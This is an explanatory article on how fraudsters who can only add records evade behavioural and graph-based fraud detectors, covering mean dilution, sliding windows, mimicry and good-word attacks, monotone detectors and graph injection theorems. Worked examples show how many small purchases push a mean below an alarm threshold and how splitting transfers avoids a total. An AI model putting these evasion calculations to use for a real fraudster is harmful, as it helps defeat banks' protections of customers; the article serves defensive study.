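# How fraudsters who can only add data evade graph-based and behavioural fraud detectors

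## Fraud detectors and the attacker who can only add data

Fraud detection means finding the accounts and transactions involved in fraud in the records of a bank, online platform or payment network. Banks look for stolen cards and laundered money, review sites look for paid positive reviews, and social networks look for automated accounts that pose as people. These organisations have too many records to read by hand, so they use software to score each account or transaction, then block the highest scorers or pass them to an investigator. Much of this software uses machine learning. Engineers train a model on past cases labelled "fraud" or "legitimate", and the model then scores new cases.

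Fraudsters adapt to fraud scoring. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) lists some documented tactics of money launderers, such as breaking a large transfer into small ones and routing money through intermediary accounts. Launderers can use these tactics only on future payments, because the bank holds the records of past payments and customers cannot edit them. Such a fraudster is an add-only attacker, who can create new records, accounts or links but cannot change or delete existing ones.

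*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) surveys research on deceiving graph-based models. In most of that work, the attacker could add, remove or redirect links anywhere in the graph, up to some limit. How far the findings apply to a fraudster who can only add data depends on how a detector turns records into a score.

### From payments to a score

Suppose a customer's account sends ten payments in its first month: six £50 purchases at supermarkets and four £900 transfers to three other accounts. A behavioural detector uses behavioural features, which are numbers or sequences that summarise what an account has done. In the simplest design, the features are a row of numbers, such as the account's payment count (10), total (£3,900), average (£390), maximum (£900) and share of payments made by transfer (40%). The trained model converts that row into a fraud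 score.

Other detectors keep transactions in order. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) studies neural networks that take in a client's history as a list, where each entry has a merchant category code (a standard label for a type of shop or service), an amount and a time. The networks resemble those that process text. But neighbouring payments, unlike neighbouring words, need not be logically connected, so a stray purchase at the end of the list does not look wrong the way a stray word would.

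Neither design uses information about who received the £900 transfers. A graph-based detector does. It treats accounts as nodes and payments as edges, and assesses an account or transaction partly by its connections. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that fraud often shows up in a pattern of connections rather than in any single account, because fraudsters share devices and addresses, work in rings and transact with victims. Payment graphs also tend to have parallel edges, which are multiple payments between the same two accounts. In the money-laundering datasets that Heijmans and colleagues used, more than half of the account pairs with any payment between them had several, and those pairs accounted for over 91% of all transactions.

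The usual model for such data is a graph neural network (GNN), which scores a node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), a paper about molecules, gives the general form. In slightly different notation, each node $v$ starts with a state $s_v^{(0)}$, here its row of features, and every round $k$ updates that state:

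$$s_v^{(k+1)} = U_k\Big(s_v^{(k)},\ \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_k\big(s_w^{(k)}, s_v^{(k)}, e_{vw}\big)\Big)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{vw}$ holds the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$, such as the amount and time of a payment. $M_k$ and $U_k$ are learned functions: $M_k$ produces a message from each neighbour, and $U_k$ merges the messages into the node's state. After one round, the example account's state contains information about its three payees, and after two rounds, it also contains information about the accounts those payees deal with. Another learned function turns the final state into a fraud score.

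The sum in the formula is only one choice of aggregation, the rule by which many records or neighbours become one value. Neighbours have no natural order, as *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) points out, so the rule must give the same result in whatever order they come. Suppose that each payee's message $m_w$ is a single number, the share of incoming money that it passes on within a day, and that the three payees have 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Counting each payee once, the common rules give:

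| Aggregation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_w m_w$ | 1.8 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{\lvert N(v)\rvert}\sum_w m_w$ | 0.6 |
| Maximum | $\max_w m_w$ | 0.9 |
| Attention | $\sum_w \alpha_{vw} m_w$ | 0.71, for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes attention, in which a small neural network computes each weight $\alpha_{vw}$ from the features of the two nodes, so some neighbours count for more than others. The rules also differ in what information they discard. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that the mean and maximum cannot distinguish a node with one neighbour of each of two types from a node with two neighbours of each type, although the sum can. Working detectors may combine several rules. Of the two models that Heijmans and colleagues attacked, one sums the messages, while the other takes their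 mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation and scales these by the number of edges.

Both of those models pass messages along each payment in both directions, so an add-only attacker can directly affect the example account's own score by choosing whom it pays. If messages ran only from sender to receiver, new payments out of the account would change its payees' states but not its own, unless a chain of payments led back to it.

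Mixing a node with its neighbours helps most under homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) measures homophily as the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. Fraudsters who connect to honest customers push the graph towards heterophily, the opposite tendency. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) reports that ordinary GNNs then fail to detect fraud nodes. Researchers have responded with GNNs built for fraud, some of which select neighbours or aggregate them in groups.

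### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to do. One basic distinction is the moment of attack. An evasion attack targets a detector already trained, through the data it has to judge. A poisoning attack works through the data on which engineers will train the detector. If the customer in the example makes extra purchases so that the bank's present model will pass the £900 transfers, that is evasion. If a gang runs hundreds of quiet accounts for a year so that the bank's next model will treat their habits as normal, that is poisoning. Sun and colleagues cover both with one formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

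$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(c_i, \hat G), y_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c_j, G'), y_j\big)$$

The attacker chooses a changed graph $\hat G$ to maximize the detector's error $\mathcal{L}$ on the targets $c_i$, whose true labels are $y_i$. The detector $f$ has parameters $\theta^*$, learned from the graph $G'$. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the original graph $G$, and poisoning if $G'$ is the changed graph $\hat G$. Both can happen at a bank that retrains every month on its own records, since payments that evaded the model in March may be in the training data for April.

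The add-only restriction limits $\Phi(G)$, the set of all changed graphs that the attacker can produce, to graphs that still contain every record, node and edge of $G$. An attacker with the same budget who can also edit and delete can produce all of these graphs too. The restriction can therefore never improve the best available attack, but the formula doesn't show how much it weakens that attack, if at all.

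Researchers usually study additions as injection attacks, which add new nodes, with their features and links, to a graph. A modification attack changes the links or features of existing nodes. Choi and colleagues prefer injection as more feasible, because modification requires privileged access to existing structures. In their definition, the attacker adds a set of nodes $\mathcal{V}_{in}$ and a set of edges $\mathcal{E}_{in}$, with $|\mathcal{V}_{in}| \le \Delta$ and $|\mathcal{E}_{in}| \le \eta$, and every new edge must touch at least one new node. This is close to the add-only setting but differs in two ways. It excludes new edges between two existing accounts, although the customer in the example can create one by paying somebody. It also lets a new account link to any existing account, whether or not its owner would agree.

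The limits $\Delta$ and $\eta$ form the budget, the number or cost of changes the attacker is allowed. Budgets take many shapes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) sets separate limits on nodes, edges and features, allows a single new node, and restricts how often the attacker may query the detector. Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *BoCloak*, an attack on detectors of social-media bots, give the general budget as

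$$\sum_{u,v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| + \|X - X'\|_0 \le \Delta,$$

where $A$ and $A'$ record the links before and after the attack and the second term counts changed feature entries. Under this count, adding a link costs exactly as much as removing one. In the world the prices are different: a follow on a social network is free, while a payment costs its full amount unless the payee is an accomplice. A success rate "with five changes" means little for an add-only attacker if some of the five were deletions.

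Attackers also differ in what they know. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. It calls an attack black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, though they may be able to submit queries. White-box attacks serve mainly as a worst-case test. An attacker without access to the real detector can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, plan an attack against it, and hope that the attack also works on the real one. Fursov and colleagues simulated this by training the target detector on 65% of their data and the surrogate on the other 35%.

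Attackers described as "black-box" can have very different amounts of information, however. The attacker in Choi and colleagues' paper has the whole original graph and some of its labels. The attacker in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper cannot query the detector but has the training graph and its labels, and can see which accounts the platform removes. An ordinary bank customer has no such data because other customers' payments are private, whereas anyone can read every payment on a public blockchain.

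### Powers in four settings

Which changes a fraudster can make depends on who keeps the record and on who has to consent to a new link:

| Power | Bank ledger | Blockchain | Review site | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append own records | Yes, by making payments | Yes, for a fee | Yes | Yes |
| Create accounts | Yes, but past identity checks | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, past sign-up checks | Yes, past sign-up checks |
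| Create outgoing links | Yes, by paying | Yes, by paying any address | Yes, by reviewing any listed business | Follows: yes. Friendships: only if the other side accepts |
| Induce links from others | Only from accomplices and victims | Only from own addresses, accomplices and victims | Partly: a shared business can link two reviewers | From accomplices; from other users only by persuasion |
| Alter existing records | No | No | Own reviews, where the site permits | Own profile, but not account age |
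| Delete existing records | No | No | Own reviews, where the site permits | Own posts and follows |

A link from someone else's account is usually the hardest thing for a fraudster to obtain. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan observe that a fake account can shape its profile and posts at will but has little or no control over its position in the graph, because the receiving account decides whether to accept a connection. In Mukherjee and colleagues' threat model, a bot can choose whom to follow but cannot force a human to follow back or change links or features that belong to others. Some threat models ignore this difficulty. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), which covers wallets, users and reviewers, includes an attacker who links a new fraudulent node to the ten best-connected legitimate nodes. This is easy where links are follows or payments, but where they are friendships, ten popular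 strangers would have to accept the request.

"Add-only" exactly describes a bank's ledger and, in practice, confirmed payments on a blockchain. Banks normally correct even a mistaken payment by entering another one. The term is approximate for review sites and social networks, where users can delete posts and unfollow people. If the platform keeps a copy of what users remove, the deletion hides nothing and gives the detector another record. On any platform, the term is also approximate when the detector covers only recent activity, as many do, because it stops considering older records.

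Whether rerouting a payment counts as adding data depends on whether the payment has already been made. Heijmans and colleagues let a white-box attacker redirect payments to new recipients while the senders and the number of payments stay the same, and they justify this by citing the launderer who reroutes outgoing money. An add-only attacker can choose the recipient of a payment not yet sent, but can't change one already in the ledger. The restriction therefore limits fraudsters who already have records. The bot that Mukherjee and colleagues inject is new, so its creator chooses nearly everything about it, whereas the customer in the example has four £900 transfers on record and can only add other activity around them. The fraud gangs in the study by Choi and colleagues are in the customer's position, because their fraud nodes are already in the graph and they add helpers.

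The feature space is the set of numbers a detector takes as input, and the problem space is the set of real actions that produce those numbers. A single payment changes several features at once, and some combinations of features can't result from any series of payments, so an attack that works on the numbers may be impossible to carry out.

### Measuring detection and evasion

Fraud is rare, so accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80 of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate payments is right about 99% of the time. Its recall, the share of fraud that it catches, is 80%. But it raises 999 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are fraud, is only about 7%. Lowering the alarm threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarises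 this trade-off in one number. It is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly the share of fraud in the data (here 0.001) for one that scores payments at random.

Heijmans and colleagues measure an attack by how far it lowers PR-AUC, a measure of the detector's overall performance. A fraudster cares more about particular accounts, so the misclassification rate, the share of targeted fraud cases that the detector classifies as legitimate, is closer to what matters to them. It should be compared with the rate before the attack, since a detector misses some fraud anyway. Fursov and colleagues instead report an "adversarial accuracy", which by their formula is the share of cases whose predicted class stays the same after the attack, whether or not the original prediction was right, so a low value means a strong attack.

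None of these measures shows whether the additions themselves attract attention. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023), a study of attacks on bot detectors, therefore measures both how often the target bot passes as human once a helper account has joined the graph and how often the detector flags the helper.

### Two questions for the evidence

Being unable to alter or delete data makes evasion hard if the best attack that only adds data, on a budget a fraudster could afford, does much worse than an attack that can add, alter and delete.

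Evasion may be easier to notice when the attacker cannot remove data. The incriminating records stay in place, so the attacker may need many additions to outweigh them, and each new account or payment is one more thing to find. A defender may also monitor the structure of the whole graph. Heijmans and colleagues penalise their own attack for changing the number of short payment loops, in which money returns to its sender after two or three steps, because a bank could monitor that number. Evasion could be both easy to carry out and easy to notice, so its difficulty and its visibility are separate questions.

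Theory, experiment and observation can each supply part of an answer. A theorem covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has devised yet, but the assumptions often describe a simpler detector than those in use. An experiment can use a realistic detector and vary one restriction at a time, but it tests only particular attacks, and if they fail, a better one may still succeed. NIST notes that defences in this field have a history of doing well against weak attackers and then failing against stronger ones. Observing real fraudsters shows which additions they make and can pay for, but it seldom shows what would have happened under other rules, and it depends on identifying the fraudsters correctly. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise one study for treating accounts deleted after a certain period as fake and those still active as real, since genuine users also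 close accounts and sophisticated fakes can persist for a long time.

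## What added records do to behavioural features

A customer cannot delete transfers from a bank's ledger but can add new ones. The new records can change the account's behavioural features a lot, a little or not at all, depending on each feature's formula.

### Totals, maxima and means

Suppose an account has sent $n$ payments with a mean of $\mu$, and the customer adds $m$ payments of $x$ each. The total rises from $n\mu$ to $n\mu + mx$, and the mean becomes

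$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu + mx}{n + m}.$$

Take an account that has sent ten transfers averaging £900, the largest for £1,200, at a bank whose detector raises an alarm when the mean payment is above £500. The customer starts making card purchases of £20. After eight purchases the mean is £509, and after nine it is £483, so the alarm stops. The total has hardly moved:

| Feature | After $m$ additions of $x$ | Before and after nine £20 purchases |
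|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | $n + m$ | 10, then 19 |
| Total sent | $n\mu + mx$ | £9,000, then £9,180 |
| Largest payment, $M$ | $\max(M, x)$ | £1,200 both times |
| Mean payment | $(n\mu + mx)/(n + m)$ | £900, then £483 |
| Transfers as a share of payments | $n/(n + m)$ | 100%, then 53% |
| Transfers as a share of money sent | $n\mu/(n\mu + mx)$ | 100%, then 98% |

Adding records can't lower a count, a maximum or a total of non-negative amounts. A total that subtracts refunds from payments can fall, because each refund counts as a negative amount. Harmless records dilute means and shares because each new record increases the denominator. Harmless neighbours have the same effect when a GNN averages over an account's neighbours instead of its payments.

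To bring the mean below a threshold $\tau$ with payments smaller than $\tau$, the customer needs

$$m > \frac{n(\mu - \tau)}{\tau - x}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 × 400 / 480, or about 8.3, so the fraudster needs nine purchases. Smaller purchases would save money but wouldn't reduce that number, since even one-penny payments would take nine. A longer history takes more purchases to dilute. An account with 1,000 payments averaging £900 would need 834, costing £16,680.

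The defender's choice of formula therefore affects how much a fraudster must add to evade detection. Nine purchases nearly halve the transfers' share of the number of payments, but to halve their share of the money, the customer would have to spend another £9,000 on something else. Replacing the mean with the median helps the defender little here, because ten purchases bring the median below £500 and an eleventh brings it to £20.

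### Windows and fading averages

All this assumes that the detector uses the whole history. If it uses only the last $k$ records, each new record pushes out the oldest one, so a fraudster can remove all earlier records from the detector's input by adding $k$ new ones.

Suppose the window holds the last ten payments, all of them transfers of £900. Five purchases of £20 replace five of the transfers and bring the mean down to £460. After ten purchases, the window contains no transfers, the total is £200 and the largest payment is £20. Over a full history, the added purchases could not have lowered the number of transfers, the total or the largest payment.

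An exponentially weighted average has a similar weakness. It gives the newest record a fixed weight $\lambda$ and shrinks the weight of everything older, so that a new payment $x$ changes the average from $S$ to $(1-\lambda)S + \lambda x$. Starting from $S_0$, after $m$ additions it is

$$S_m = x + (1-\lambda)^m (S_0 - x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $S_0$ = £900 and $x$ = £20, six purchases bring the average to £488. Each purchase removes a tenth of the transfers' remaining influence, which never reaches zero. The formula does not depend on the length of the history, so the account with 1,000 payments, which needed 834 purchases to dilute an ordinary mean, needs only six here and five against the window of ten.

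A defender can close this gap by measuring age in days instead of records. Adding purchases doesn't make a transfer older, so the total for the last 30 days can only rise as the customer adds payments within those days. The customer can still wait for the transfers to drop out of the window, but this delays any further fraud.

### Mimicry attacks and good words

The idea of hiding bad records among harmless ones comes from computer security. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies software that looks for intruders by monitoring a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or sending data. One such detector, pH, learns which runs of six consecutive calls occur in normal use. It then counts the unfamiliar runs among the last 128 calls and slows the program down as the count rises.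 This is a window of the kind just described, so 128 calls without an unfamiliar run would return the count to zero.

In Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack, an attacker who controls a program wants it to make a particular series of system calls. The attacker pads that series with calls that have no effect, such as a request to open a file that does not exist, until every run of six calls looks normal. This does not require exploiting the window. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of sequences that raise no alarm and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of sequences that do what the attacker wants. An undetected attack exists exactly when $\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{M}$ is not empty. For detectors like pH, a computer can check this quickly, and Wagner and Soto's search took less than a second.

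They tried the search on a published attack against a file server. It found nothing at first, because three of the attack's calls always created an unfamiliar run, whatever padding surrounded them. They then substituted a slightly different attack that did comparable damage without those three calls. For this version, the search found a sequence of well over 100 calls with no unfamiliar runs, in which only eight calls did the attacker's work. They checked the sequence against the learned database but did not build a working attack from it.

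Padding succeeded only when the attacker could also change the incriminating actions. A fraudster who is still planning can do this by choosing different payments and putting harmless ones between them, but one whose transfers are already in the ledger cannot change them.

Spam filters have a different weakness, because many of them give credit for signs of innocence. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe filters that add up a weight for every word in a message. In a naive Bayes filter, the score is

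$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})},$$

where $X_i$ records whether word $i$ is present. A word that is commoner in legitimate email has a negative weight, so adding it lowers the score. A good-word attack adds such words until the message passes, and leaves the advertisement as it was.

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer with no access to the filters, who chose words by comparing public collections of English text with archived spam, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Using a few thousand test messages to find better words reduced these numbers to 59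 and 20, and using more than 60,000 reduced them to 29 and 9. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already been using them.

The attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, depending on the filter and the word list. The only effective defence the researchers found was frequent retraining. After they retrained the filters on attacked messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This defence depends on the filter's owner retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which the researchers "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

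### Detectors that additions cannot evade

Retraining is a race, but some detectors need not run it. Let $R$ be an account's records, $A$ any set of added records, $\phi(R)$ the row of features and $f$ the fraud score, with an alarm at $\tau$ or above. Assume that

- additions never lower a feature, so $\phi(R \cup A) \ge \phi(R)$ in every position of the row;
- the score never falls as features rise, so $u \ge v$ implies $f(u) \ge f(v)$.

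If the detector flags the account, then $f(\phi(R)) \ge \tau$. Additions can only raise the features, and higher features cannot lower the score, so

$$f(\phi(R \cup A)) \ge f(\phi(R)) \ge \tau,$$

and the detector still flags the account. The proof sets no limit on the number of additions, and it holds even against a white-box attacker. A detector whose score never falls when certain features rise is called monotone.

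Neither assumption is enough on its own. The bank's alarm is monotone in the mean payment, but added purchases lower that mean. In the spam filter, added words can only change features from "absent" to "present", but some of those features have negative weights, so adding the words lowers the score.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove this result for malware and any set of changes open to the attacker. They also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands those changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. The transformation can be little more than the detector's own score, so the converse does not help an engineer build such a detector. But it does mean that any detector that protects completely against additions must be equivalent to a monotone one.

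Malware researchers have built such detectors because malware authors face much the same constraint as add-only attackers. Adding unused code to a program is easy, but removing code may break it. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues started with 13 categories of features and assessed how easily an attacker could change each one in either direction. They kept eight, some only in part, and dropped the ones an attacker could change at will, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

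They recoded some of the features they kept. They replaced the number of files a program opens with yes-or-no features for whether the number is at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A digital signature from a trusted company is evidence of innocence, and an attacker can easily remove one but can't easily obtain one, so they recorded its absence. They then trained XGBoost, a program that adds together the outputs of many decision trees, with a setting that stops any split in a tree from giving higher values of a feature a lower score.

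The authors trained both kinds of detector on earlier scans and tested them on later ones, using 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The authors call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security", though some of it presumably comes from the discarded features and not from the constraint.

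They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector in that pair caught 56%, and additions could not hide those programs. Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its antivirus service in late 2018, running monotone models alongside its ordinary ones because the monotone models catch less malware overall. According to the company, one of the monotone models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches.

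Payment histories resemble the logs used in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, which applies monotone neural networks to the record of what a program does as it runs. A new line in the log can raise the predicted probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. The detector can classify the program at any time, and later harmless activity will not reverse a malicious classification.

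How much a detector loses by being monotonic depends heavily on its design. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studies Android malware and treats each app as a set of text strings that name its permissions, the functions it calls and similar properties. Its detector, MalSets, converts each string into a row of numbers with an unconstrained neural network, then keeps the largest value in each position across all the strings. Only the final step, which turns those maxima into a score, must have non-negative weights.

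Taking maxima was not enough by itself. An unconstrained final step could treat a high maximum as a sign of innocence, and a white-box attacker who inserted up to 100 pieces of harmless code hid 96.5% of the malware that the detector had caught. With non-negative weights in the final step, the attacker hid none, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 48.1% to 38.4%, a relative loss of about 20%. Making boosted decision trees monotone lowered their F1 score by 37%, and giving a standard neural network non-negative weights throughout lowered its score by 65%.

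A bank could apply the idea by scoring each payment separately with any model and keeping the highest score. Adding harmless purchases would then never lower an account's score. But ten payments that are suspicious only as a group would not produce a high score, so the bank would also need features such as counts and totals.

### Why fraud detectors resist the constraint

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers a problem closer to fraud, the detection of spam accounts on Twitter. Its training method adds one decision tree at a time. A solver then searches all possible inputs, not just those in the data, for a pair that breaks the required rule. If it finds one, the method retrains the detector under a constraint that rules out that pair, and repeats the process until the solver proves that no violations remain. Training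 on the 40,000 Twitter accounts typically took 29 hours, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost.

At first sight, monotonicity costs very little here:

| Detector | Spam accounts caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, monotone | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, monotone plus four other rules | 81.6% | 2.4% |
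| Linear model with non-negative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% |

However, the monotone rule applied to only six of the 15 features, and additions can still lower some of those six. Two of them measure links as a proportion of an account's tweets. The score must not fall as these ratios rise, but a spammer who has posted ten tweets, each with a link, can halve the ratio by posting ten without links. The theorem does not apply because added records can lower the ratio, even though the detector is monotone in it. Gimenez and colleagues warn malware researchers against histograms for the same reason. An attacker cannot easily remove a program's readable text, but can reduce the proportion of any one character by adding text that doesn't contain it.

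Chen and colleagues list the link ratios among the features that a spammer can change easily, and some of their other rules cover these features. Under one rule, if the detector is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, no change to a single such feature can reverse its decision. They extend this guarantee to changes within one group of related features, such as the two link ratios. But it does not cover the simplest thing that a spammer can add, a tweet without a link, because that changes both the number of tweets and the link ratios, which belong to different groups.

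The other difficulty is that fraud detectors need evidence of innocence. Of the six constrained features in the Twitter detector, two count in an account's favour, its age and its number of followers. Chen and colleagues included followers because they are expensive. They collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers. The rule ensures that losing followers never makes an account look more innocent, so a spammer who wants to benefit from this feature has to pay for more followers. This makes evasion cost money but does not prevent it.

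Banks would find it hard to give up features that added records can lower, such as ratios and means. Consider a building firm that sends ten transfers of £900 to suppliers in a week, along with wages, taxes and hundreds of small purchases, and a new account that sends ten similar transfers and nothing else. If the features are counts, totals and maxima, every one of the firm's is at least as high as the new account's. A monotone detector must then give the firm at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the new account without also flagging the firm. Ratios and means exist largely to solve this problem by adjusting for the size of an account, but this adjustment also makes dilution possible.

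More specific features would reduce the conflict. A monotone detector has to score a harmless app at least as high as a piece of malware if the app has all the features that the detector can use to recognise the malware. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it used every string. By analogy, a count of payments to accounts that victims have already reported should suit a monotone fraud detector much better than a count of all payments, since few honest firms would make many payments to reported accounts.

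A defender can also keep any evidence of innocence that criminals cannot create by adding data, as Incer and colleagues did with trusted signatures. A bank might use the result of an identity check this way. But the guarantee holds only if criminals cannot obtain that evidence, and in malware they have obtained it. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates, and that the makers of the LockerGoga ransomware signed a version of it with one.

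Finally, the theorem applies to each account separately, so it guarantees that a flagged account stays flagged, but not that the detector will flag the next account the same fraudster opens. A launderer who expects an alarm at a total of £8,000 can send £9,000 through three accounts at £3,000 each, without deleting anything or diluting any feature. To catch this, the bank has to work out that the three accounts belong together, which requires information about their connections.

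## Theorems comparing added accounts with edited connections

When a bank scores accounts by their connections, a fraudster can change an account's score by changing its connections. Whether deleting incriminating links is more powerful than adding innocent ones depends on the detector, as a small example shows.

### One fraud account and its neighbours

Suppose a detector gives every account a suspicion value between 0 and 1 from its own records, then scores each account by averaging its value with those of its neighbours. A fraud account has a value of 1.0 and three neighbours with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so its score is

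$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9}{4} = 0.9.$$

The fraudster opens four innocent-looking accounts, each with a value of 0, and connects them to the fraud account. The total is still 3.6, but it is now averaged over eight accounts, so the score falls to 0.45. If the fraudster could instead delete all three old links, only the account's own value would remain and the score would rise to 1.0.

Other aggregation rules give different results:

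| Rule | Before | After adding four neighbours of value 0 | After deleting the three old links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the detector used the sum and raised an alarm at 2, deleting the links would evade it, but adding the accounts would not. Adding accounts fails here only because none of the values is negative. The messages in a trained GNN can be negative, like the weights of innocent words in a spam filter, and adding four neighbours with a value of −0.5 each would lower the sum to 1.6.

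Under the mean, the fraudster loses little by being unable to delete. With up to three changes, it is best to spend them all on adding innocent neighbours. With four, the best mixtures of additions and deletions only match the 0.45 that additions alone achieve. Deletion starts to help at five changes, when deleting all three links and adding two accounts gives 0.33, compared with 0.40 for five additions.

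The new accounts have scores too. A helper whose only neighbour is the fraud account averages its own 0 with that account's 1.0, so it scores 0.5, which is higher than the fraud account's new score. A bank with an alarm at 0.5 would miss the fraud account and flag all four helpers. Linking each helper to one more innocent account would lower its score to 0.33, but would require four more links.

### Replacing an edited link with a new account

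Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compare injection with modification in general terms. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied spam accounts on Twitter.) In their notation, a graph $G$ has a matrix of links $A$ and a matrix of node features $X$. The attacker chooses a changed graph $G'$ to minimise an attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$, usually the negative of the detector's training loss, so a lower value means more harm. A modification attack must satisfy

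$$\|A' - A\|_0 \le \Delta_A, \qquad \|X' - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \Delta_A + \Delta_X \le \Delta,$$

where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_X$ limit the number of changes to links and features, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each feature change. An injection attack leaves all existing entries as they are and appends new ones:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{atk} \\ A_{atk}^T & O_{atk} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{atk} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad |V_{atk}| \le \Delta, \qquad 1 \le d_u \le b.$$

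Here $A_{atk}$ holds the links between new and old nodes, $O_{atk}$ holds the links among new nodes, and $V_{atk}$ is the set of new nodes. Each new node $u$ can have up to $b$ links, and its features can take any values between the lowest and highest in the original data.

Their first theorem concerns a linearised GNN, which is a GNN without its non-linear steps. Its output after $k$ layers is $\hat{A}^k X \Theta$, where $\hat{A}$ is the link matrix scaled by the nodes' numbers of links and $\Theta$ holds the learned weights. The theorem assumes that training is over, that every node has at least one link, that the budgets are small compared with the graph, and that both attackers play optimally. Then for every modification budget $\Delta_{mod}$ there is an injection budget $\Delta_{inj} \le \Delta_{mod}$ for which

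$$\mathcal{L}_{atk}(f(G'_{inj})) \le \mathcal{L}_{atk}(f(G'_{mod})).$$

In other words, injection does at least as much harm with an equal or smaller budget.

The proof replaces each edited link with a new node. Suppose the modification attacker adds a link between a fraud account $u$ and an honest account $v$. The injection attacker creates an account $w$, links it to both, and chooses its features so that $u$ receives the same signal. Let $d$ be an account's number of links before the attack, plus one for the account itself. In a one-layer model, the edited link adds $X_v/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$ to the state of $u$, and the new account adds $X_w/\sqrt{3(d_u+1)}$. The two are equal if

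$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\;X_v.$$

Because $v$ has at least one link, $d_v$ is at least 2 and the square root is at most 1. Since the permitted range includes zero, the features of $w$ therefore stay within it. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to any number of layers by induction. Once the injection attacker has matched the edited link, they can adjust the features of $w$ to do more harm. The modification attacker has much less freedom, because $v$ is somebody else's account, with features already set.

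This is consistent with the rule that a restriction can never improve an attacker's best attack, because the modification attacker in the theorem cannot create accounts. An attacker who could both create accounts and edit connections would do at least as well as one limited to either. The theorem suggests that a fraudster who can open accounts loses little by being unable to connect other people's accounts.

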